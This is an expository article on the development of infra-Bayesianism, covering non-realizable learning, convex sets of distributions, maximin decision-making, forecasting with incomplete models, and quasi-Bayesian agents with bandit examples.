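# How Infra-Bayesianism Was Developed: The Search for the Right Mathematical Objects

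## The problem the framework was meant to solve

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which spreads probability over a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen, and the agent shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predict well. An infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior over hypotheses, but each hypothesis may describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open.

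Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, developed the theory. Kosoy came from software engineering and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of making advanced AI safe. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* recounts that Appel had meant only to condense Kosoy's scattered posts into one short one. The mathematics in those posts turned out not to work, Kosoy found a more general object that did, and the short post became five months of joint work. Almost all the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's; Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and wrote everything up. *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* lists the result among the MIRI publications from that year that the institute found most interesting.

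In an interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI-safety research, Kosoy said she wanted to make it possible to prove things about how an AI system will behave. But a proof that assumes the system's hypotheses include a true description of the world does not cover a system operating in the real world. The same problem arises in other questions about advanced AI. For instance, a system that improves itself has to reason about itself, and it cannot have a perfect model of itself.

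Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) dealt with an observer that predicts but does not act. In a series of short forum posts beginning in October 2019, she extended the idea to agents that act. The joint sequence followed in August 2020. On 6 April 2021, a long restatement, *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs*, reworked the sequence's treatment of how beliefs depend on the agent's own policy.

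### What a Bayesian learner is promised

Learning theorists call a problem realizable if one of the learner's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly, and non-realizable otherwise. In the realizable case Bayesian learners have a strong guarantee, which Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 and which goes by the name of merging of opinions. Take two observers with different priors, P and Q, over infinite sequences of observations, and suppose they agree about which events have probability zero. Their forecasts then merge, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out the theorem, in the sense that the quantity

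sup over D of | P(D | x₁,…,xₜ) − Q(D | x₁,…,xₜ) |

goes to zero as the shared observations x₁,…,xₜ pile up. Here D ranges over all future events, including those arbitrarily far off, so long-range forecasts become as reliable as short-range ones.

Now let Q be the true process instead of a second observer. Suppose the learner's prior has "a grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true process some weight w > 0, however small. Then P(E) ≥ w·Q(E) for every event E, so the learner gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under Q. The theorem requires only this, so the learner's forecasts converge to the truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that if the learner also acts, its forecasts become right about the course of action it follows, but its beliefs about what other courses would have led to can stay wrong forever.

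Without the grain of truth, the guarantee no longer holds. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition on events of probability zero is essentially necessary for merging. A learner that watches coin flips illustrates the failure. Suppose it assumes that the flips are independent with an unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, its probability for heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips really are independent with a fixed bias, this probability converges to that bias.

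Suppose instead that the flips alternate, with heads on odd rounds and tails on even ones. The learner's prior gives probability zero to the flips alternating forever, even though they are certain to do so. Its forecast settles at one half, the best forecast under any of its hypotheses, and it never learns the pattern.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds a worse case, in which the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The learner's forecast never converges. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side.

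Statisticians have recovered part of the guarantee for learners whose hypotheses are all wrong. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proved that under certain conditions the learner's probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence rate, meaning those whose log-likelihood per observation falls least below that of the true process. In his worked example, the true process emits 1s in blocks of even length, separated by blocks of 0s of any length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, each predicting the next symbol from some fixed number of previous ones. None is the true process, but some come arbitrarily close, and the learner's forecasts of the next symbol end up right.

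The main condition in Shalizi's theorem is that, for each hypothesis, the log of the likelihood ratio between the hypothesis and the true process, divided by the number of observations, converges. Stationary ergodic processes, whose long-run averages settle to fixed values, are the standard case that meets this condition, and Shalizi's own example is one of them. Diffractor and Vanessa call this the best non-realizable result for passive Bayesian inference that they found, and describe it simply as relying on ergodicity. The doubling runs violate the condition because the share of heads keeps swinging between one third and two thirds, which makes the log-likelihood per flip swing too for every bias other than one half.

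Kosoy thought the assumption was far too strong for the real world. In the AXRP interview, she described an ergodic world as, roughly, one that converges to a stationary distribution, as a physical system does when it reaches thermodynamic equilibrium, and said that all the interesting things happen before then. Shalizi also saw no way, at least with his techniques, to guarantee convergence through conditions on the prior alone. His results cover a learner that only observes, and Diffractor and Kosoy found few comparable results of any kind for agents that act.

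### An agent inside its own world

Kosoy argues that no list of hypotheses is long enough to cure non-realizability. To learn from its hypotheses, an agent has to compute what each of them predicts, so running the agent takes more computation than running any single hypothesis on its list, a point Kosoy made about forecasters in 2017. But the agent is part of the world, so an exact description of the world would include an exact description of the agent and take at least as much computation to run as the agent does. An exact description of the world is therefore not on the list.

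*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same case in terms of size. It contrasts Alexei, who stands outside the environment he acts on, with Emmy, whose environment contains her. Emmy is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it in her head, and she cannot begin Bayesian reasoning over possible environments. An earlier forum post on incomplete models, *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage*, observes that an agent also cannot simulate a second agent of equal power without falling into an infinite loop.

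A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* offered a counterexample to the argument from computational difficulty. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about a function that labels graphs with numbers. Under the first, the label is the size of the largest set of points that are all connected to one another; under the second, it is the size of the largest set of points with no connections between them. Both are intractable to compute in general. But a learner that can choose its own test cases can ask for the label of a fully connected graph with n points, which is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. This one label distinguishes the hypotheses, so the learner never has to compute either on a hard case.

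The respondent in the same thread accepted the example but denied that it generalises. They argued that, outside contrived cases, nobody will find a class of hypotheses that people can specify in practice, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. This seems right to me, but it is a judgement about the universe rather than a proven result.

 No theorem about learners in general stands behind it.

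### Problems that contain a predictor

Work in decision theory led to the same difficulty. Decision theorists have long argued over Newcomb's problem, in which a powerful predictor called Omega sets two boxes before an agent, who may take the first box alone or take both. The second box holds $1,000. Omega has already predicted the choice, and has put $1,000,000 in the first box if it expected the agent to take only that one. Otherwise, it has left the first box empty.

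Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The money is already in the first box or it is not, and taking the second box adds $1,000 either way, so the causal agent takes both and leaves with $1,000. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken them. Taking only the first box is excellent evidence that it is full, so the evidential agent does that and leaves with $1,000,000.

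Both theories do badly in counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the flip, an agent disposed to pay can expect ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950, and an agent disposed to refuse can expect nothing. But when Omega asks for the $100, the coin has already come up heads, and the agent can no longer win the million. The causal agent and the evidential agent both update on the result, see that paying would gain them nothing, and refuse. Either would have bound itself beforehand to pay if it could, but Kosoy told AXRP that such agents need an external crutch to do this.

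Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that was best before it observed anything, where a policy is a complete plan of what to do after each thing the agent might see. A UDT agent takes one box and pays the $100. UDT is meant to do well in every situation where something predicts the agent and acts on the prediction.

Kosoy held that UDT lacked a rigorous definition. To compare policies, an agent using UDT must work out what would have happened had it followed a different one, including what Omega would then have predicted. If Omega never errs, the case in which it predicts one box and the agent takes two has probability zero, so the ordinary rules of conditional probability don't define what follows from it. Researchers had tried starting with an objective description of the universe, such as a program, locating in it every copy of the agent and everything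 "logically correlated" with the agent, and imagining all of these changing together. Formal proposals existed, but in Kosoy's view none made this procedure precise in a way that gave the right answer in all the standard problems. She was judging the field from the standpoint of her own alternative.

Filan, the podcast's host, suggested to Kosoy that her framework handles both predictors and worlds outside the agent's hypotheses. She answered that handling predictors is a special case of handling such worlds. Suppose a predictor called Omega has a perfect model of an agent called Bob. If Bob also had a perfect model of Omega, it would contain a perfect model of Bob himself, which the previous argument rules out. So Bob cannot fully model anything that can predict him, and a world that contains such a predictor is non-realizable for him. On this view, Newcomb's problem calls for a better account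 of learning, and the agent should derive its counterfactuals from the model it learns. In Kosoy's eventual treatment, an imaginary opponent guesses in the predictor's place.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

To allow hypotheses that do not fully describe the world, Kosoy represented each one as a convex set of probability distributions, an object she took from the field of imprecise probability. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. In her simplest example, the world consists of one bit. A distribution over that world is a single number, the probability that the bit is 1, and a convex set of distributions is an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The agent believes that the true probability lies somewhere in the interval but has no opinion about where. Uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the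 economist Frank Knight.

An agent with such a belief cannot maximise expected utility, since each member of the set gives it a different expectation. Kosoy instead used maximin, which chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility. Diffractor and Kosoy personify the worst case as Murphy, an imaginary opponent who sees the agent's policy and then picks the member of the set that gives that policy the lowest expected utility.

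Two bets show how this differs from having a single probability. A ticket that pays $1 if the bit is 1 has an expected payoff between 30 and 45 cents, so the maximin agent values it at 30 cents. A ticket that pays $1 if the bit is 0 has an expected payoff between 55 and 70 cents, so the agent values it at 55 cents. The two tickets together always pay $1, so the agent values the pair at $1, even though the separate values add up to 85 cents. With a single probability, the separate values would always add up to the value of the pair. The 15-cent difference equals the width of the interval, and the agent can recover it by hedging, which here means holding both tickets.

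A Bayesian may ask why the agent does not average over the interval and use 0.375. Filan asked Kosoy a version of this question, and her reply concerned worlds more complex than one bit. Averaging a set of distributions gives a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about exactly what the set was meant to leave open. The agent can also compute this distribution, as it can every distribution it is able to average. Kosoy said that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", and that they run into trouble because the belief is false and they hold it with probability one.

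*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to show the problem's cost in dollars. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each of the four combinations of answers is equally likely. Omega, who knows the answers and can predict how the other player will bet, chooses which question to ask. The other player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

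Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet has no influence on the true answer. Whichever question he hears, he must think one of the two answers is at least 50% likely, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting and always bets. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega asks him a question he will get wrong, so his average result is ¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. He could avoid this loss by supposing that his bets somehow change the answers, but that is an odd thing to believe.

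Ingrid, Bob's infra-Bayesian counterpart, has Knightian uncertainty about how Omega picks the question, which she represents with a set containing every distribution Bob might have adopted. However she bets, the set includes a distribution under which Omega asks the questions she will get wrong, so betting loses money in the worst case. Declining is worth zero under every distribution, so she declines. But she would turn down the same bets against a questioner who picked at random, and if that set were her only hypothesis, she would give up 5 cents a round for as long as the game went on.

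## Convex sets as hypotheses in sequence prediction

A forecaster watches an endless sequence of observations and, after each one, gives a probability distribution over all future observations. In her 2017 paper, Kosoy proved that a forecaster can learn a property of the sequence even when the rest of the sequence is too complex to learn. She used convex sets of distributions as hypotheses and called them incomplete models.

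Suppose the observations are bits and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. As an incomplete model, this hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to those bits being 0. One member of the set makes the odd-numbered bits fair coin flips, and another makes them all 1. The set is convex because any weighted average of distributions that give an event probability 1 also gives it probability 1. Kosoy told Filan (2021) that the odd-numbered bits could be uncomputable, meaning that no program can generate them.

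An earlier forum post, *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage*, gives an example with two bits. A distribution over two bits assigns probabilities to 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the possible distributions form a tetrahedron with one corner for each outcome. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single point of the tetrahedron, whereas the hypothesis that the two bits differ is the whole edge between the corners for 01 and 10.

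The post also explains how a short program can define a very large set of distributions. The program may flip fair coins, and it may also read bits from an oracle that have no assigned probabilities. For the even-bits hypothesis, the program would print 0 in the even positions and copy the oracle's bits into the odd ones. Each possible oracle yields one distribution, and the incomplete model contains all of these distributions and their averages.

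### Why an average over the set does worse

A Bayesian could replace the set with an average of its members, such as the distribution in which the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair coin flips. But if that average predicts the odd bits poorly, the learner can end up rejecting a correct rule about the even bits.

For example, suppose the even bits are all 0 and a tenth of the odd bits are 1, in a pattern that none of the learner's hypotheses describes. The learner has two hypotheses. The first is the average just described, and the second is that every bit has an independent 10% chance of being 1. The first assigns each observed pair of bits a probability of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second assigns 0.9 to the even bit and about 0.72 to the odd bit (the geometric mean over the observed odd bits), or 0.65 to the pair. The odds therefore shift toward the second hypothesis by a factor of about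 1.3 per pair, or more than a hundred billion after 100 pairs. The learner ends up giving each even bit a 10% chance of being 1, even though every even bit is 0.

Adding a hypothesis with the right frequency of odd 1s would fix this case, but a rival that captured some further pattern in the odd bits could then overtake it. In 2009 Marcus Hutter listed a related open problem in his field. He asked whether Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method whose prior covers all computable hypotheses, can predict relationships between bits in a sequence that also contains uncomputable information.

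The incomplete model assigns no probabilities to the odd bits, so they never count against it. But it therefore assigns no single probability to the sequence observed so far. Bayes' rule requires that probability to compare hypotheses, so Kosoy had to find another learning method.

### What the forecaster can learn

Let H be a countable collection of incomplete models, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Kosoy proved that there is a single forecaster F with the following property. For every model M in H and every distribution μ in M, if μ generates the observations x₁, x₂, …, then with probability 1

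dₙ( Fₙ(x₁,…,xₙ), Mₙ(x₁,…,xₙ) ) → 0 as n → ∞.

Here Fₙ is the forecast after n observations, Mₙ is the model updated on those observations, and dₙ is the distance from the forecast to the nearest member of the updated model.

If each observation has finitely many possible values, the updated model consists of the ordinary conditional distributions of every member of M that gave the observations positive probability, plus any limits of those distributions. In more general spaces, where an observation may have probability zero, Kosoy requires only a suitably closed family of convex sets that almost surely contains the right conditional distributions. She notes that this condition keeps Mₙ from being too small but not from being too big. The theorem would hold trivially if Mₙ contained every distribution.

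The true distribution does not have to be on any list, or even computable, as long as it belongs to one of the sets. It may also depend on the forecasts. An opponent who reads each forecast and picks the odd bits to make it wrong cannot stop the forecaster from learning that the even bits are 0. Several incomplete models can be true of the same sequence, and the forecast then approaches all of them. Kosoy placed her setting between the realizable case and the fully unrealizable one, in which the sequence is arbitrary and the usual guarantees cover only short-term forecasts.

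The distance is a version of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also known as the earth mover's distance. For two distributions μ and ν,

d(μ, ν) = sup over f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of ( E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] ),

where ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value of f plus the steepest rate at which f changes from one sequence to another. One can think of f as a bet. Two distributions are close if every bet with limited stakes, whose payoff changes little between similar sequences, has nearly the same expected payoff under both.

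The definition of "similar" has to change with time. Under a fixed definition, any two sequences that share a long enough past would count as nearly identical, so any two forecasts consistent with the past would be close and the theorem would be trivial. Kosoy therefore rescales the metric at every step. In her example, two sequences with the same past are at distance 1 if they differ in the next observation, and at distance 2⁻ᵏ if they first differ k observations after that.

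This convergence is weaker than that in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which uses total variation, the largest difference in probability over all events. Consider a forecaster that, after n bits, predicts zeros for the next n even bits and fair coin flips for all later ones. Its Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance from the even-bits model goes to zero, because its errors lie further and further in the future. Its total variation distance stays at 1, because it always gives probability zero to the even bits being 0 forever. Kosoy's theorem makes forecasts reliable at any fixed distance ahead, but not at all distances at once, as merging of opinions does. She left open whether her theorem also holds for total variation. The theorem also doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

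### Bets against the forecast

The proof adapts logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Logical induction treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets prices so that no trader in a given class can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. The forum post *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* proposed running such a market on future observations, with a trader for each incomplete model.

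In Kosoy's version the market's prices are the forecast μ. A trader chooses a payoff β(μ, x), which may depend on both the forecast and the sequence x that eventually occurs, and pays its expected value under the forecast. The trader's profit is

β(μ, x) − E_μ[β(μ, x′)],

where x′ is a sequence drawn from μ. If the forecast gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1, for example, a ticket that pays $1 on that outcome costs 30 cents. A market dominates a trader if, on every sequence where the trader's possible losses stay bounded, the trader's possible winnings stay bounded too.

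Kosoy first shows how to dominate one trader. Given how the trader would respond to each possible forecast, the market uses a forecast that puts all its probability on the sequences where the resulting bet pays the most. The bet then costs as much as it can ever pay, so the trader cannot profit. Suppose a trader assigns a 70% chance to the next bit being 1, and buys tickets below 70 cents and sells them above, in amounts that shrink as the price nears 70 cents. At a forecast of 70%, this trader makes no bet. If a trader buys at every price, the forecast rises to 100%.

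The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists, provided the bet varies continuously with the forecast. Without continuity, such a forecast may not exist. For example, a trader who bought one ticket at any price up to 50 cents and sold one at any higher price would have some chance of a profit whatever the forecast.

To dominate countably many traders at once, the proof merges them into one. Adding up their bets would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited winnings. Kosoy therefore replaces each trader with a weighted sum of copies that have budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down a copy's bets whenever they could lose more than its budget. A copy with budget b gets weight 1/b³, and the kth trader gets weight 1/k², so the merged trader can lose at most π⁴/36, or about 2.7. If any of the original traders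 could win without limit at bounded risk, the merged trader would make a profit, which the forecast prevents.

The remaining step is to find traders that force the forecast toward a true model. If the forecast lies outside the updated convex set Mₙ, then by the Hahn–Banach theorem a hyperplane separates the two. This hyperplane corresponds to a bet with a higher expected payoff under every member of the set than under the forecast. The model's trader makes this bet, which has a positive expected profit whichever member of the set is true. For the even-bits model, the trader can bet that upcoming even bits will be 0 whenever the market's probability for this is not close to 1. These bets do not involve the odd bits, so the trader loses no money if the odd bits follow a strange pattern.

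The argument fails for sets that are not convex. For example, a set might have just two members, one certain that all bits are 0 and the other certain that all bits are 1. Before the first bit, a forecast that gives each a 50% chance is outside this set, but no bet against it has a positive expected profit under both members, because whatever the trader gains under one it loses under the other.

Each trader also has a tolerance ε. It bets nothing while the forecast is within ε of the model, and beyond that its bets grow with the distance. If the model is true, the expected profit on each bet is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. Bets on the distant future take a long time to pay out, so the trader places a new one only when its earlier bets are nearly settled.

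Kosoy then uses the theory of martingales, which describes gamblers' running totals, to show that with probability 1 the trader's losses stay bounded, and that its winnings grow without limit if the total amount it puts at risk does. But the market dominates the trader, so its winnings are bounded. The total at risk must therefore be finite, so the bets shrink to zero and the forecast ends up within ε of the model. Giving every model a trader for each of the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on brings the distance between forecast and model to zero.

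### What was new, and what it would take to compute

Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, had already extended the market beyond logic. In the original market, a deductive process proves more and more statements, which narrows down the possible combinations of truth values. Kosoy replaced these combinations with the points of any compact space, such as sequences of bits or of real numbers, and replaced the deductive process with a shrinking series of sets of points. Traders could bet on any continuous function of the outcome, so expected values no longer needed a separate construction.

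For the forecasting paper, she also made the observations random. She credits the defensive forecasting of Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) with similar ideas, though that method forecasts only the probability of the next bit. MIRI announced her result in *New paper*, which presented it as evidence that the methods of logical induction are useful for prediction problems unrelated to logic.

Earlier work on "sleeping experts", which are predictors that make forecasts only in some rounds, could already do part of what the forecaster does. In Kosoy's main example, the bits of a sequence come in pairs, and the second bit of each pair copies the first. If only the next bit matters, an expert that forecasts only the second bit of each pair is enough. But incomplete models can also restrict an observation without predicting it. If the observations are whole numbers from 0 to 3, a model might require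 only that the next one be odd. If there are three possible readings, a model might require that each always have a probability of at least 0.1. Such a model covers any process seen through a sensor that, 30% of the time, reports one of the three readings at random.

Kosoy set aside the question of how much computation is needed in these works. In the January 2017 post, Kosoy wrote that this question is often important, but that numerical approximations would only obscure questions about what an observer can learn in principle. The fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable forecast exists but does not give a practical way to find it.

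In an informal note, she wrote that a Bayesian with a modest number of efficiently computable hypotheses can update efficiently, but that dominating even a modest number of efficiently computable traders seemed intractable because it requires finding a fixed point. She suggested a way around this for traders whose bets follow the downhill slope of a convex function on the space of forecasts. The forecast that minimizes the function leaves such a trader no profit, and minimizing a convex function is a well-studied and tractable problem. For an incomplete model, the function would be roughly a penalty that grows with the forecast's distance from the set, and the market would choose the forecast with the lowest total penalty. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance is not smooth enough for this to work as it stands. She thought this could probably be fixed, but did not plan to work on it right away.

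### A forecast is not a decision

The theorem is about an observer that cannot affect what it sees. *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* had gone further by proposing an agent that would take its beliefs from the market and then maximise expected utility in the usual way. The agent's policy was expected to become Pareto optimal for any true incomplete model, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every member of the set and better under some.

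This is a weak guarantee. In the betting game with Omega, Bob's policy of always betting can be Pareto optimal, because no policy does better against a questioner who happens to ask the questions he gets right, but he still loses money against Omega. The market's forecast is one distribution, and the theorem constrains it only where the model does. If an agent's payoff depends on the odd bits, the forecast can still be badly wrong about them, and the agent would act on it anyway.

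The post acknowledged that the agent would also have to explore to correct its beliefs about courses of action it does not follow. A commenter suggested letting the traders recommend exploratory actions, but warned that this might amount to a group of agents that take turns acting and gain influence when they do well.

Diffractor and Vanessa later explained that an agent's hypotheses have to be sets of environments that respond to its actions. The agent also needs a rule for choosing an action when the best action differs between environments in a set.

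## Quasi-Bayesian agents: the same hypotheses used for acting

An agent's observations depend on its actions, so its hypotheses have to describe environments. An environment maps the history so far and the agent's next action to a probability distribution over the next observation. Together, an environment μ and a policy π, which may be randomized, determine a probability distribution over complete histories, and therefore an expected utility E_μπ[U].

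In forum posts from late 2019, Kosoy turned the incomplete model into a convex set of environments. For example, the hypothesis that the left lever always turns on the light becomes the set of all environments in which it does, whatever the right lever does. She called an agent quasi-Bayesian if it has a prior over such sets and applies maximin within each.

A convex set contains the weighted averages of its members, so Kosoy needed to define a weighted average of two environments. She had already done so in April 2019 for a different purpose.

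### A space in which environments can be mixed

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents that care about things they do not perceive. One example is a donor in Dominica whose gift to a malaria charity saves someone in Africa. The obvious way to model such an agent is to give the world hidden states and assign a reward to each.

Suppose, for example, that after every move the world is in either a good state, worth 1, or a bad state, worth 0. The agent has two actions. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one. Under the other, the effects are reversed. The agent sees the same thing whatever happens, so it never finds out which hypothesis is true. Since the hypotheses call for opposite policies, no agent can learn to do well under both, even though no mistake in this world is irreversible.

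The hypotheses differ only in which label they attach to which state. Kosoy compares caring about this difference to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no observable effects. She therefore defined states by their observable consequences and called them instrumental states. Two descriptions of the world describe the same instrumental state if they lead to the same distribution over histories under every policy. An instrumental state specifies how the world will respond to anything the agent might do from then on, so the space of instrumental states is also the space of environments.

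The definition builds environments one step at a time. Only one environment lasts zero steps. An environment that lasts n + 1 steps specifies, for each action, a distribution over the next observation and, for each observation that can occur, an environment that lasts n steps. An infinite environment is a sequence of finite ones, each extending the one before.

A half-and-half mixture of two environments should behave as if a hidden fair coin had chosen between them at the start. Averaging their probabilities separately at each step gives a different result. Suppose one environment always shows a 1 and the other always shows a 0. Averaging at each step would produce a series of independent coin flips, whereas the hidden coin produces either all 1s or all 0s.

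Kosoy's construction avoids the problem by multiplying what follows each observation by the probability of that observation. If the first environment shows a 1 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, their half-and-half mixture contains 0.45 of the first environment's continuation and 0.05 of the second's. Dividing by the total, 0.5, gives weights of 90% and 10%, as Bayes' rule does after a 1. She states that, under any policy, the mixture's distribution over histories is the weighted average of the two environments' distributions. A policy's expected utility in the mixture is therefore the weighted average of its expected utilities in the two environments.

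The resulting space differs from a space of probability distributions. If an environment lasts one step and has two actions and two possible observations, 0 and 1, then two numbers describe it completely: the probability of observing 1 after each action. The possible environments therefore form a square. At its centre, each action gives a 1 half the time. This point is a mixture of the environment where both actions give 1 and the environment where both give 0, but it is also a mixture of the two environments where the actions give opposite results. The agent can take only one action, so it can never find out whether the other would have given the same result, and the space does not distinguish the two mixtures.

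If the agent has only one action, an environment reduces to a distribution over sequences of observations, which is the object in the 2017 forecasting paper. Kosoy also showed that the space of environments is compact when there are finitely many actions and observations. Murphy can therefore always pick a worst environment from a closed set for a given policy, at least when utility discounts the future as described below.

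### The guarantee a quasi-Bayesian agent should have

Suppose the agent receives a reward rₙ between 0 and 1 in each round n. Kosoy defined its utility as

U(γ) = (1 − γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where γ is a discount factor below 1 and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. Consider an agent that earns nothing for 100 rounds while it learns, and 1 in every round after that. Its utility is γ¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.37 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.99 when γ is 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the cost of any fixed period of learning disappears.

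Kosoy wanted the agent to exploit every true property of its environment that it can understand. If the true environment belongs to a set M in the agent's prior, then, as γ approaches 1, the agent's expected utility should reach at least the maximin value of M:

max over π of min over μ in M of E_μπ[U(γ)].

For example, suppose an agent guesses each bit of a sequence and earns 1 for every correct guess. It has the hypothesis that the even-numbered bits are all 0. If it guesses 0 in the even rounds and flips a private coin in the odd ones, it will be right in half the odd rounds whatever those bits are, and earn 3/4 per round in the long run. No policy can guarantee more, since the odd bits might be fair coin flips. An agent that acted on the market's forecast would have no such guarantee in the odd rounds.

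But an agent with several true hypotheses gets a weaker guarantee than the forecaster, whose predictions approach all the true models at once. Suppose the odd bits are all 1, and the agent has this as a separate hypothesis. Each hypothesis alone guarantees the agent 3/4. The two together would let it guess every bit correctly, but it is still guaranteed only 3/4 unless its prior also contains the combined hypothesis.

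Kosoy formalized the goal in terms of regret. A policy's regret on a hypothesis is the highest worst-case utility that any policy can achieve on it, minus the policy's own worst-case utility. Its Bayesian regret is the average of this regret over the prior. A policy learns the prior if its Bayesian regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, and a prior is learnable if some policy learns it.

Some priors are not learnable. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and choosing one locks the other forever. The agent has two equally likely hypotheses. In one, the left door gives a reward of 1 in every round and the right door gives nothing, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Every policy then has an average regret of one half, however patient the agent is. Kosoy's informal description, that the agent can exploit any true property it understands, therefore holds only for learnable priors,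 and ordinary Bayesian agents face the same limit.

She used maximin mainly because it leads to reasonable guarantees for agents that know only some properties of their environment, as she told a commenter who asked why it was the right rule. She thought there might also be a more philosophical defence, similar to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives expected-utility maximisation from axioms about preferences. She had seen papers along these lines but had not read them in detail.

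Maximin can seem too cautious when the prior contains only one hypothesis, which is why Ingrid gives up 5 cents a round by refusing to bet against a questioner who picks at random. If her prior also contained the hypothesis that the questioner picks at random, learning the prior would require her to earn close to 5 cents a round in the long run if that hypothesis were true. She could do so by betting at first and stopping for good if her losses grew too large. Maximin applies within each hypothesis, and a more specific true hypothesis can raise the amount the agent can count on. If the prior contains no such hypothesis, the objection that maximin is too cautious still holds.

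### A bandit with a polynomial lower bound

Kosoy had not yet studied algorithms for quasi-Bayesian learning in any depth. She used a multi-armed bandit problem to show that such learning could be easier than learning with no assumptions. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Her example has an arm for every number x between 0 and 1, and each arm always gives the same reward r(x), also between 0 and 1.

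Suppose first that the agent knows that r is a polynomial of degree at most d. Then d + 1 samples determine r. If d is 2 and the arms 0, 0.5 and 1 pay 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, the only possible reward function is 0.1 + 2.4x − 2x². The best arm is 0.6, which pays 0.82, and the agent can choose it without sampling any more arms.

If the agent instead knows nothing about r, the rewards of the arms it has tried imply nothing about the others, and the best arm may be a single point that it never tries. So no algorithm can guarantee that it will find the best arm or even approach its reward.

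In Kosoy's intermediate case, each hypothesis states only that r is nowhere below a particular polynomial f of degree at most d. If the hypothesis is true, the agent is guaranteed to be able to get at least the maximum of f. The agent has to do as well as the highest guarantee from any true hypothesis. Kosoy's algorithm chooses the polynomial with the highest maximum among those still compatible with the samples, and tries the arm where that maximum lies. The reward is then either at least that maximum or low enough to refute the polynomial.

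When d is 1, every lower bound is a straight line, so its maximum is at one end of the interval. Suppose the agent starts with a line whose value is 1 at arm 1, tries that arm and gets 0.6. Some of the remaining lines have value 1 at arm 0, so it tries that arm next and gets 0.1. Now no remaining line exceeds 0.6, so the agent returns to arm 1 and stays there. These two samples are enough however irregular r is between the ends. If arm 0.37 gives 0.95, the agent never finds out, but it still meets the guarantee, which is much weaker than finding the best arm.

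For higher degrees, the maximum may lie anywhere in the interval, and the agent may need many more samples. Kosoy did not derive a convergence rate, but she thought the algorithm would probably converge quickly when d is low, and that this was likely a special case of a general result about hypotheses with few parameters.

Later she compared two toy models and concluded that agents learn equalities much more easily than inequalities. In one model, the hypotheses are points in a D-dimensional space, and an outcome is compatible with a hypothesis if a certain linear equation holds. The agent always acts on the remaining hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward. Whenever the actual reward is lower than guaranteed, the outcome rules out that hypothesis, and the remaining hypotheses span a space with at least one fewer dimension. The agent therefore makes at most D mistakes.

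In the other model, the arms and hypotheses are points on a d-dimensional sphere, and a hypothesis h only sets a lower bound of h·a on the reward from arm a. Murphy can give a reward of 1 − ε on every arm except those very close to the true h. Each sample then rules out only a small patch of the sphere, and the number of rounds the agent needs to bring its shortfall below ε grows at least as fast as ε^(−d/2). Reducing ε by a factor of 100 multiplies this bound by 10ᵈ. This result shows that having few parameters isn't enough to make inequalities learnable in as few rounds as equations. It doesn't refute her conjecture about low degrees, because the polynomial bandit also has inequalities for hypotheses but its arms lie on a line.

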